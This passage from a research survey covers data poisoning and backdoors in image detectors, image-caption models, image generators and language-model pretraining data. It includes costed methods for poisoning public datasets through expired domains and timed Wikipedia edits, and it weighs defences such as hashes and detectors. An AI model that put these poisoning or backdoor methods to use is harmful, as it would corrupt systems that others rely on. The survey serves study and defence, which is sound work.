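| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

These budgets are far larger than the 1% or less that many attacks on image classifiers need. Poisoning 20% of a collection of 1,456 pictures, or up to about 290 pictures, gave a success rate of at most 10%. The attack did better in its original tests against YOLOv3, where it succeeded 48.5% and 75.7% of the time on two general collections with 30% of the images poisoned. On the military pictures, the budgets that worked best also damaged the detector so much that its developers would probably notice.

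The patch may not have caused most of the errors. Liezenga and colleagues found that the poisoned detectors often mistook other vehicles for trucks in pictures without a patch, sometimes as frequently as in pictures with one. A detector trained on data in which 30% of the images are wrongly labelled "truck" may guess "truck" too often, with or without a patch. Comparing it with a detector trained on the same wrong labels but no patches would separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the labels. Patch size made no consistent difference. The researchers conclude that an attacker would need trial and error to find settings that work, and would presumably have no opportunity to do this.

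They still call military detectors vulnerable, because even the lower success rates could cause harm in an operation. Their data limits what they can conclude either way, because the collection is small and consists mostly of pictures taken from the ground, and they added every patch digitally.

### Searching the images for patches

The defence in the same study, AutoDetect, checks the training images before anyone trains a detector on them. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well but artificial patterns badly. AutoDetect averages the rebuilding error over every 25-by-25-pixel window in the image and takes the highest average as the image's score. The defender sets a cut-off by scoring a small set of images known to be clean (99 for the military collection).

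Liezenga and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. With patches 25 pixels wide, AutoDetect reached 0.94 on the military pictures and about 0.97 on the two general collections. PAD, an existing method for locating patches, reached 0.90 on the military pictures but only 0.63 on the largest collection. Methods designed to find defects in factory products did little or no better than guessing.

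AutoDetect is much weaker against small patches, because the window averages their error with that of the scene around them. If the rebuilding error were, for example, 0.022 on the patch and 0.010 elsewhere, a 25-pixel patch would fill the window and give an average of 0.022. A 10-pixel patch would fill only 100 of the window's 625 pixels, so the average would be about 0.012, which ordinary detail in a clean picture could easily exceed. In the tests on the largest collection, AUROC fell from 0.965 for 25-pixel patches to 0.53 for 15-pixel patches and 0.50 for 10-pixel patches. A smaller window raised AUROC to 0.83 for 15-pixel patches but only to 0.63 for 10-pixel patches.

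The researchers doubt that such small patches affect a detector enough to matter. Their attack results don't settle this, because the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate against YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning. They did not test AutoDetect on photographs of real patches, which have shadows and perspective like everything else in the scene, or check whether removing the flagged images protects the detector.

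### Patterns seen from the air

The best physical evidence in this area comes from attacks on finished models. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined whether a force could hide a valuable vehicle from an opponent's AI in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of the risks to US military systems. They computed colourful patches to confuse three detectors, assuming that the attacker had full knowledge of each one. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. They then printed patches, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet (120 metres). Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

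Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work against long-range surveillance. They add that a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would still leave a vehicle visible once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is enough to track it. This assumes that failures are spread randomly, but neighbouring frames look almost the same, so in practice a patch would probably work for long stretches and then fail for long stretches.

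A poisoner's painted pattern must be clear despite the camera's distance, both in the recordings that become training data and when the deployed system sees it. Such a trigger can be much simpler than a computed patch, perhaps two broad bands of colour, so it may remain visible from further away, though the Jeep tests did not measure this.

Distance is less of an obstacle in radar imagery. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from reflected radar pulses. A corner reflector, a cheap metal object with three faces at right angles, appears in that picture as a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reflector one foot (30 centimetres) wide can obscure nearby objects. When they simulated reflectors on military vehicles, the score of a detector that located and identified ten vehicle types fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. This attack, too, was on a model that had already been trained,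 but it suggests that a small object can be conspicuous enough to serve as a trigger.

### If the opponent's analysts write the labels

Suppose a force paints stripes on its supply trucks and leaves its tanks plain. The opponent's analysts label every picture correctly, but in their training set stripes occur only on trucks. In wartime the force paints stripes on its tanks and hopes the detector will classify them as trucks. This would be a clean-label backdoor with a physical trigger. A military attacker has one advantage over someone who posts pictures online, because a force may own every example of its newest truck and so influence almost every picture of it.

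The experiments with digital images suggest that a pattern on correctly labelled pictures is an unreliable trigger by itself, and works better when the pictures are hard for a network to recognise. Camouflage might make a truck hard for a network to recognise, but that is conjecture. Liezenga and colleagues consider clean-label attacks on object detectors a possible future threat. They consider them a greater threat than BadDet because they would need less poisoned data and be harder to spot by eye.

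Correct labels can also undo the attacker's work. After simulated reflectors lowered the radar detector's score to 32, Zhang and colleagues retrained it on vehicles with reflectors, and the score recovered to 56. The detector had learned to recognise vehicles despite the bright spot. Similarly, the stripes would work only while they appeared only on trucks. A force that used them on tanks in battle would give the opponent pictures of striped tanks, and each correctly labelled picture would weaken the backdoor.

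Strom tried to measure how much harder poisoning is than evasion. He used simulated two-dimensional points and a simple statistical classifier that sorted them into two classes, and assumed that the attacker knew both the data and the method. In 10,000 trials, he measured the smallest change to a target point that would get it misclassified, then how large a single poisoned training point had to be to have the same effect. The poisoned point was on average 165 times larger than the change. The classifier relies on class averages, and moving one of n training points moves the average by only 1/n of that distance. The ratio therefore probably depends on the size of the training set, and an attacker who supplied many points could make each one less extreme. The result is weak evidence about neural networks trained on photographs. The poisoning also reduced the classifier's accuracy to about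 78% of its earlier level, so a developer who tested it would have noticed.

A force could also try to change what the opponent's system treats as normal. Some systems watch a port or a base and raise an alarm when activity departs from a baseline. If 40 vehicles normally stand at a base and the force adds 5% a week, there will be 106 after 20 weeks, with no sudden jump to trigger the alarm. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this kind of gradual attack on network traffic, against a detector that learned from everything it had not flagged. Their evidence transfers poorly to imagery because vehicles cost far more than data packets and human analysts may also be counting the vehicles. A system that learns vehicle types from analysts' labels has no such baseline, so parking more trucks in view would only give it more correctly labelled trucks.

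The cheapest option is to keep an object out of the recordings. If a force stores a new vehicle under cover until war begins, the opponent has no pictures of it to label. This is secrecy rather than data poisoning, since the force neither adds nor alters training data, but it also exploits a model's dependence on the data its developers have collected. The Jeep tests give a rough idea of the effect. None of the three detectors had a class for Jeeps, and two had been trained on satellite pictures of urban and semi-urban areas, not deserts. Without any patches, all three still located the Jeep in most frames. Two classed it as some kind of vehicle, while the third often labelled it a building. Judging by this one vehicle, a gap in the training data makes an object harder to identify, but detectors can still locate it.

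### Why defence writers disagree

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military systems in peacetime, so that their drones misidentify American vehicles in a war. He argues that poisoning data takes fewer resources than finding and repairing the damage, and that an opponent who stops trusting its AI may return to slower human decisions. He also warns that opponents could do the same to American systems, which depend on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

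Conti's attacker usually works from inside the system. He expects the best results from a compromised engineer in the opponent's programme, or from agents placed in a laboratory, a contractor or a data repository. Such people could change labels and possibly the model itself. Conti recommends small, cumulative distortions to avoid detection but offers no experiment showing that they work. He concedes that corrupted data would only make misidentification more likely, especially when combined with camouflage and decoys.

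Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls poisoning a major strategic vulnerability that extends to surveillance and targeting. He argues that an outside attacker may not need to breach anything if future systems are likely to collect the corrupted material anyway, and that the poison can then lie dormant until a crisis. His summary illustrates this with four cases: a chatbot, public web resources, a propaganda network and a model trained on medical data. They support his general point about open data, but none involves a military sensor.

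Zhang and colleagues reach a more sceptical conclusion about attacks that hide objects, which they consider less dangerous to US forces than academic research implies. They studied evasion and not poisoning, so their reasons need checking one by one:

- Knowledge: they argue that an attacker needs to know a lot about the target. Their own test on a small image classifier gives this limited support, since the attack cut its accuracy from 73% to 8% with full knowledge and still cut it to 18% with none. Attacker and defender drew on the same image collection, which made the attacker's task easier.
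- Access: an intruder who can alter an opponent's data digitally can also do more destructive things. This is an objection to poisoning by intrusion, though Conti would answer that poisoning is easier to deny and can stay in place until a war.
- Cheaper methods: in their audio tests, lowering the sampling rate of a recording cut a speaker-recognition system's accuracy from 82% to 32%, while a computed attack cut it only to 70%. Likewise, a force that wants to hide a tank can put it under a roof.
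- Retraining: once a defender notices an attack, retraining the model against it is often easy. A backdoor gives the defender nothing to notice until the trigger appears, so this reassures only after the first use.
- Several sensors: a printed pattern does not fool radar. The same is true of a painted trigger, whether the attack is evasion or poisoning.

They did not study decoys, although they note that a defender could retrain on the false alarms that decoys cause. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that attacks from academic papers may fail in the field, and that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical for someone who already has access.

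Much of this disagreement comes from assuming different attackers. Conti's insider can write labels, while the force in the RAND study can only change what a sensor sees. The evidence is much closer to RAND's position for a force that can only place objects in view of a camera and leaves labelling to the opponent. The strongest results on object detectors required changed labels, and in the Jeep tests a printed pattern quickly lost its effect as distance increased.

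DARPA, the US military's research agency, intends its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to test some of these arguments with measurements. DARPA notes that most demonstrations of attacks on AI were done in laboratories, where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, so the results may not carry over to military operations. SABER is to give the military a red team with tools for attacking AI-enabled ground and air systems under operational conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists poisoning among the weaknesses at issue, along with physical patches and model theft.

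DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the work to discriminative AI, meaning systems that classify or detect, and excludes language models. It also allows attacks that tamper with the computer environment in which a model runs. A successful SABER attack could therefore rely on breaking into that environment. It would be evidence about placing objects in front of a camera only if the red team had no other access.

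## Public datasets: expired domains and edits made before a snapshot

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves, but an outsider first has to find a way to get it there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of several public datasets an outsider could have controlled, and what that would have cost. In the slides for a talk of the same name, Carlini (2023) explains that they did this work because researchers had written about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, but there were almost no real attacks.

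### A list of links

The largest image datasets are too big to hand out as files. LAION-5B covers five billion images, or several hundred terabytes, and privacy and copyright law give its maintainers further reasons not to distribute copies. Instead, they publish an index that lists a link to each image and a caption that software took from the web page where the image appeared. Developers who want the dataset run a program that visits every link and saves whatever comes back.

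A dataset's maintainers collect one version of an image, but developers who download it from the same link months or years later may train on another. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the image between those two dates. The simplest way is to buy an expired domain name. When the previous owner stops paying for the name, anyone can register it and put new images at the old addresses. The attacker doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when, because every later download gets the new images.

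The buyer of an expired domain is an input-only attacker, who controls the image but cannot edit its caption in the index. The index attaches the old image's caption to the new image, and no annotator checks whether the two match. The attacker can therefore get wrong labels into the training set by choosing domains whose captions already contain the words they want.

### What the domains cost

Carlini and colleagues counted a domain as expired if four lookups, made from two data centres in May and August 2022, found no record of it. It was buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale, excluding names held by resellers. They then worked out how many images an attacker could control by buying the domains with the most images per dollar. The table shows three of the datasets, with image counts calculated from the percentages.

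| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | For $60 a year | For $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.01% (41,000) | at least 0.05% (204,000) |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.01% (75,000) | at least 0.10% (747,000) |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.01% (330) | at least 0.08% (2,600) |

Older datasets tend to contain more expired domains, but new ones have them too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of it, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the links and some domains had expired in that time.

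Buying an expired domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To find out how many people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests for a year. Ordinary web crawlers also visit such domains, so the researchers counted an IP address as a download only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's links on those domains and at least half of its requests were for those links. They found at least 10 downloads a month of LAION-400M, 5 of COYO-700M and 29 of CC-3M, and over 800 across all the datasets. The method misses anyone who spread a download over several addresses or fetched only part of a dataset.

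Nobody received a poisoned image, because the researchers' server answered every image request with the standard "not found" error. Downloading programs skipped the image, as they would have if the domain had stayed expired. The researchers also put up a page on each domain explaining the study and offered to return the name to its former owner.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. In CC-3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and was serving different images, but it belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. They found no sign of the attack in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains that hosted at least one changed image.

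### How few pairs change an image-caption model

Developers use datasets like these to train models such as CLIP, which match images with captions. One network turns an image a into a list of numbers f(a), and another turns a caption b into a list g(b) of the same length. Training makes f(a) and g(b) more similar when the image and caption come from the same entry, and less similar when they don't. To classify a new image, the model compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match.

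Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured how much poisoned data it takes to manipulate such a model. To make the model classify a photograph x* as a basketball, an attacker adds copies of x* to the dataset, each with a different caption about basketball. The attacker uses several captions because training could fit a single pair by changing g for that caption and leaving f(x*) unchanged. When there are many captions to fit, changing f(x*) is easier than changing g for each one.

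Three poisoned pairs among the three million in CC-3M, or 0.0001% of the dataset, were enough to make 40% of the trained models give the attacker's label. That is a thousandth of the share that Carlini's chains of blended pictures needed in unlabelled data. With 15 pairs in a dataset of 15 million, the attack worked on 20% of the models. Backdoors needed more poisoned pairs. When the researchers put a small patch on 300 different images in CC-3M and gave them captions about the desired class, the model misclassified images with the patch 50% of the time.

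For these backdoors, the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number at 300 and enlarged the dataset from 50,000 pairs to three million, the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened only once the dataset passed a million pairs. They measured strength here by the similarity the model assigned to two unrelated images with the patch, because measuring success rates would have taken far more computation. Larger models were also easier to poison. A network with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, while networks with 30 million learned it every time.

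Both studies cover CC-3M, so their figures can be compared directly. An attacker could have controlled about 330 of the dataset's images for $60, or about 2,600 for $1,000. The attacks needed three images to make a model misclassify one chosen photograph and 300 to plant a backdoor. But Carlini and Terzis let their attacker write the captions, while someone who buys a domain has to use the captions already in the index.

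Carlini and colleagues tested that harder case on LAION-400M. For each of ten photographs, they chose a wrong label, such as "apple", and found 1,000 entries whose captions contained that word and whose images were hosted on cheap domains. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with the photograph. Buying the domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered copy gave the chosen wrong label to six of the ten photographs. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag ten other harmless pictures as unsafe, and succeeded with 90% of them.

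A thousand images is 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and $60 would have bought domains hosting about 40 times as many. The success rates are rough, because the researchers trained a single model and had only ten pictures for each test. They also chose labels that appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains, and an attacker who wanted a rare label might not find enough captions. The researchers did not try to plant a backdoor this way.

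People who upload a picture before the maintainers build their index, including artists who alter their own work, can usually write its caption, so they have the powers that Carlini and Terzis assumed an attacker would have. But they cannot be sure that anyone will collect the picture. The makers of LAION-400M also used an existing CLIP model to drop pairs that did not seem to match. That check should catch many photographs of trucks captioned as apples, but a domain buyer replaces the picture after it has been done.

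Defences designed for classifiers do not always work for models trained on captioned images. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) points out that many of these defences rely on class labels, which captions lack.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Developers who train on Wikipedia normally use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which the Wikimedia organisation publishes twice a month, rather than copying the live site. A malicious edit that is in place when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot, even if an editor removes it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

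The attacker has to edit an article shortly before the snapshot program copies it. Wikimedia publishes the snapshot schedule, and the program copies articles in a regular order, so the researchers could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. To estimate how long a malicious edit would last, they measured how long editors took to undo past edits over an 18-month period. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit.

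An attacker who edits too early gives volunteers time to notice, while one who edits too late misses the snapshot. If a is the attacker's adjustment to the predicted time, the expected success rate is

A(a) is the average, over all articles, of the chance that no one reverts the edit before the snapshot, with that chance counted as 0 if the edit is made too late.

At the best value of a, this came to 6.5%. The researchers say they "can poison 6.5% of Wikipedia documents", but that would require editing every article. For an attacker interested in a few articles, 6.5% is better read as the average chance that an edit to one article ends up in the snapshot.

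The estimate leaves out limits on how fast one user can edit and bans on accounts or addresses, which the researchers expect would keep a real attacker well below 6.5% of the encyclopedia. They also picked the best value of a with hindsight, which raises the estimate. Two other choices lower it: they used cautious bounds on when each article was copied and allowed only one attempt per article. They made no edits themselves, so they estimated the speed of reversal from ordinary bad edits. A plausible false date might go unnoticed for longer than vandalism.

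The same calculation for 35 other languages gave a median of 8.2%, and 22 of them were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a page will be copied. Models for those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

The effect of a poisoned snapshot depends on what else is in the training data. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. By contrast, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent collection of pretraining text.

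### Hashes and delays

A well-known remedy for split-view poisoning is for the maintainers to store a cryptographic hash of each image in the index. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. The downloading program computes the hash of each image it receives and discards the image if the hash doesn't match the one in the index.

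Checking hashes also discards many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who insisted on matching hashes would lose over 60% of the images still available. Websites often resize, crop or recompress pictures, and each of these changes the hash. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a picture to match one. Hashes also can't reveal a picture that was already poisoned when the maintainers recorded its hash.

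After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets published hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. However, people who download a dataset may not check its hashes. Two older collections of celebrity faces already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

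Peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. They added that LAION-400M's maintainers had made hashes optional because many users preferred a more accurate model to a secure one.

The researchers proposed two changes to Wikimedia's snapshots. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over a full day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an edit made at a random time would then fail for about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in that time. The researchers found that editors had undone about 50% of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so waiting a day would leave a fifth as many as remain after five minutes.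 The delay would slow the release and increase dependence on trusted editors. Neither change stops an edit that looks correct to a person, or an attacker who keeps restoring a reverted edit from new accounts.

Both remedies need a trusted party who either recorded the original or reviews changes. Common Crawl, the archive of web pages that supplies most pretraining text, has no such party. The researchers suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also discard anything published only once.

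### Guidance and new measurements in 2025 and 2026

According to SecureWorld's *AI and Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* calls both attacks viable threats and recommends hashes and randomised or delayed snapshots. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it. Its prices and its 6.5% figure for Wikipedia come from the 2023 paper, and it still describes Wikipedia's snapshots as taken at known times. Han and colleagues also cite the 2023 domain figures in their 2026 paper as proof that poisoning is practical. The prices behind those figures are from July 2023, and different domains will have expired since.

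Graf and colleagues measured another way in, the comment sections of other people's websites, where the attacker supplies the label as well as the input. The researchers multiplied three probabilities, using pages from a late-2025 crawl and the filters that produced Dolma 3:

- The page has comments: 3.4% of 181,857 pages.
- The comment survives when software extracts the text from the page: 71.9%.
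- The page then passes the filters for language and quality: 5.5%.

The product is about 0.13%, so a comment campaign across the whole crawl could reach roughly twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. Researchers have found that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. To get that many, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, but only about 6,500 of those would have comments, so the attacker would post far fewer than 190,000 comments.

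Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with their own text rather than posting new ones, so their estimate does not account for moderators, spam filters or sites that refuse the post. They also assumed that a crawler would return after the comment appeared. They applied the same method to online advertisements, another way for an outsider to put text on other people's pages, and found that this route fails because the crawler does not save the advertisements' text.

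## Artists who alter their own pictures before they are scraped

Artists who post their work online can influence a model that trains on it only through what they upload. Some now use tools to alter their pictures first. Glaze is meant to stop a model from imitating an artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to damage what a model learns about a subject, such as dogs or fantasy art.

An imitator can download a published image generator and fine-tune it on 10 to 20 of an artist's pictures. According to *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, the artist adds a "cloak" of small pixel changes before posting, and a generator that trains on cloaked pictures learns an incorrect version of the style. This assumes that most of the pictures the imitator collects are cloaked. Nightshade attacks the original generator, which a company trains on hundreds of millions of scraped pictures, so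 altered pictures will be a small minority. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tried Glaze's method on the original generator and needed 800 altered pictures, about as many as they needed when they attached wrong captions instead.

### How a picture of a dog teaches "cat"

A generator such as Stable Diffusion compresses each training picture into a list of features and learns to produce features that fit a caption. When a user asks for a dog, it produces the features it has learned for "dog" and turns them into pixels. If a picture captioned "dog" looks like a dog to a person but has the features of a cat, it teaches the generator to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

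To make such a picture, Shan and colleagues start with a photograph of a dog, x, whose caption is closely about dogs. They ask an open-source generator for "a photo of a cat" and use the result, x_a, as an anchor. A computer then looks for the change δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0),

where F gives the features of a picture and ‖δ‖ estimates how different the altered photograph looks to a person. The second term is zero until that difference exceeds a budget p, so the computer can change the features freely as long as the photograph still looks like the original. This is a feature collision, as in the attacks on image classifiers. It took 94 seconds per picture on average.

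The caption remains true, so an honest annotator would agree with it. Shan and colleagues let their attacker write the caption, which an input-only attacker cannot do, but this matters little. When they replaced all the captions with ones written by a captioning program, the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%, because the program still recognised a dog and supplied the label the attacker needed.

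### Why a hundred pictures can be enough

Any one subject usually appears in only a small share of the pictures in a large collection. Shan and colleagues examined LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned pictures, and found that over 92% of the nouns in its captions appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the total. An attacker therefore has to outweigh only the unaltered pictures of the chosen subject and of closely related subjects.

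Nightshade's pictures also reinforce one another more than unaltered ones do. For example, its altered photographs of dogs all push the model's output for "dog" towards the same typical cat. Unaltered photographs of dogs differ in composition, background and caption wording, so their effects on the model's parameters partly cancel out.

Shan and colleagues tested their attack on 121 subjects and styles in four image generators. They trained one generator from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated the other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pictures each, as companies do to keep a model current. An attack counted as successful if an image classifier assigned the generated picture to a different subject or style. The researchers also asked 185 people to judge the pictures. The attack succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 altered pictures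 and more than 84% of the time with 200. Simple mislabelling needed 500 to 1,000 pictures for similar results.

The small numbers depend on the size of the update. If dogs appear in 0.1% of the new pictures, as they do in the large collection, an update of 100,000 contains about 100 unaltered pictures of dogs, so 100 altered ones would equal them in number. In the model trained from scratch, 90% success took about one altered picture for every fifty unaltered ones, and the number needed grew in proportion. The three published generators had learned each subject from an average of 986,000 related pictures. At the same ratio, poisoning a subject during that first training would take about 20,000 altered pictures. This extrapolates far beyond the tests, but it suggests that "fewer than 100" applies to small updates and not to a large model's first training. By contrast, the 300 poisoned pairs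 that Carlini and Terzis used to plant backdoors in image-caption models stayed about equally effective as the dataset grew.

The attack also worked well on other generators. When Shan and colleagues made 200 altered pictures with one generator and trained a different one on them, the success rate was 72–90%, compared with 87–96% when they used the same generator for both. Poisons for image classifiers usually lose much more of their effectiveness when the target model has a different design.

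Makers of web datasets already use filters that look for mismatched captions. These filters found 89% of the pictures that were only mislabelled, but 47% of those altered with Nightshade. Removing that 47% lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4%, because enough altered pictures remained.

### Related prompts, and the whole model

Poisoning the word "dog" also damages the images a user gets by asking for a "puppy", because the generator represents the two words in similar ways. Shan and colleagues poisoned single subjects in Stable Diffusion XL and measured the attack's success rate for other words, grouped by their distance from the poisoned word in the model's text features.

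| Distance from the poisoned word | Average number of words | 100 altered pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Unpoisoned generators also drew the wrong thing up to 8% of the time, so the last row shows no effect. The damage sometimes spread through associations that these distances don't measure. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures of dragons and pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter, but not pictures in the style of Van Gogh.

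Poisoning many subjects at once damaged the whole generator. When the researchers poisoned 250 subjects with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL also failed on subjects they had not attacked, and it scored worse on standard measures than a generator from 2017. The 25,000 altered pictures made up a fifth of the update, alongside 100,000 unaltered ones. The generator trained from scratch needed 500 poisoned subjects for similar damage, or about 5% of its training data at 100 pictures each.

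### Pictures that teach a model nothing

Other researchers have tried to make pictures useless for training. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) add noise that makes the training task too easy. Most poisoners try to raise a model's error, but they choose the noise δ to minimize the error, ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y). The model can then predict the label from the noise alone. Because its error on that picture is already close to zero, training does little to adjust the parameters to what the picture shows. The model then fails on ordinary pictures, which lack the noise.

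Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, took the opposite approach. They altered each picture until an already trained network misclassified it, then kept the correct label. An altered picture of a dog might have the features of a cat and the label "dog", so a model trained on it learns to call real cats dogs. A network trained on the altered pictures classified 99.99% of them correctly but only 6% of the unaltered originals.

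Both methods greatly reduce a model's accuracy when every training picture is altered. With ε, the limit on pixel changes, set at 8, Huang and colleagues reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 20%, and Fowl and colleagues reduced it to 6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. On the full ImageNet collection, Fowl and colleagues reduced accuracy from 67% to 1.5%.

The effect almost disappears once the developers have some clean pictures. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for models trained on altered and clean pictures together and for models trained on the clean pictures alone.

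| Share of pictures altered | Huang: whole mixture | Huang: clean part alone | Fowl: whole mixture | Fowl: clean part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | – | 94.6% | – |
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| 90% | not tested | not tested | 85.3% | 82.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – | 6.3% | – |

Even with 90% of the pictures altered, the model was slightly more accurate than one trained only on the clean 10%. On ImageNet, accuracy was 48% with the altered pictures included and 45% without them. The alterations hid information in those pictures from the model but did not spoil what it learned from the others.

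An outsider who controls 1% of a classifier's training pictures is therefore unlikely to make it worse overall this way. A dictionary attack ruined SpamBayes with 1% of the mail, but SpamBayes was a much simpler learner. The two whole-model attacks with Nightshade needed smaller shares, perhaps because they trained the model on wrong answers for hundreds of subjects that each had few unpoisoned pictures. But 5% of a collection of 600 million would still be 30 million pictures.

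Altering pictures works better for owners who only want to keep their own data out of a model. When Huang and colleagues altered every picture of a bird in CIFAR-10, the model failed to recognise birds but classified other things normally. They also altered all the training photographs of 50 people in a face collection that included 10,525 other people. The model recognised those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues lowered the 16% figure to 8%. The protection was weaker when the system only had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, because it had learned from the unaltered photographs how to compare faces.

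Developers can also undo much of the effect through adversarial training, in which they keep altering pictures to confuse the current model and train it to classify them correctly. This brought accuracy on Fowl and colleagues' data back up to 83%. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. On unpoisoned ImageNet, it lowered one network's accuracy from 76% to 48%.

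### Removing the cloak

An imitator who has downloaded protected pictures can process them before training. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this against Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not against Nightshade. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures from each of ten artists, then asked people to compare the results with imitations made from unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, people would prefer each kind half the time.

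The best single method was to add a little random noise to each picture and run it through a program that enlarges images and cleans up noise. For the median artist, people then preferred the imitation made from protected pictures to the one made from unprotected pictures more than 40% of the time, whichever tool the artist had used. An imitator who tried four methods and kept the best result for each picture did at least as well as one with unprotected art. Even without processing, people preferred the imitation made from Glaze-protected pictures 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%, and attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning program.

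One limit of the study is that its judges were online workers, not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Protection also varied widely among the ten artists, and it held up best for those whose style the generator imitated poorly even from unprotected pictures.

Glaze's makers had already responded to an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). Their objections, as Hönig and colleagues summarise them, were that its evaluation relied on automatic scores and that the method worked poorly for artists who were not already famous. Hönig and colleagues used human judges, and their best method did about equally well for historical artists (42%) and contemporary ones (44%).

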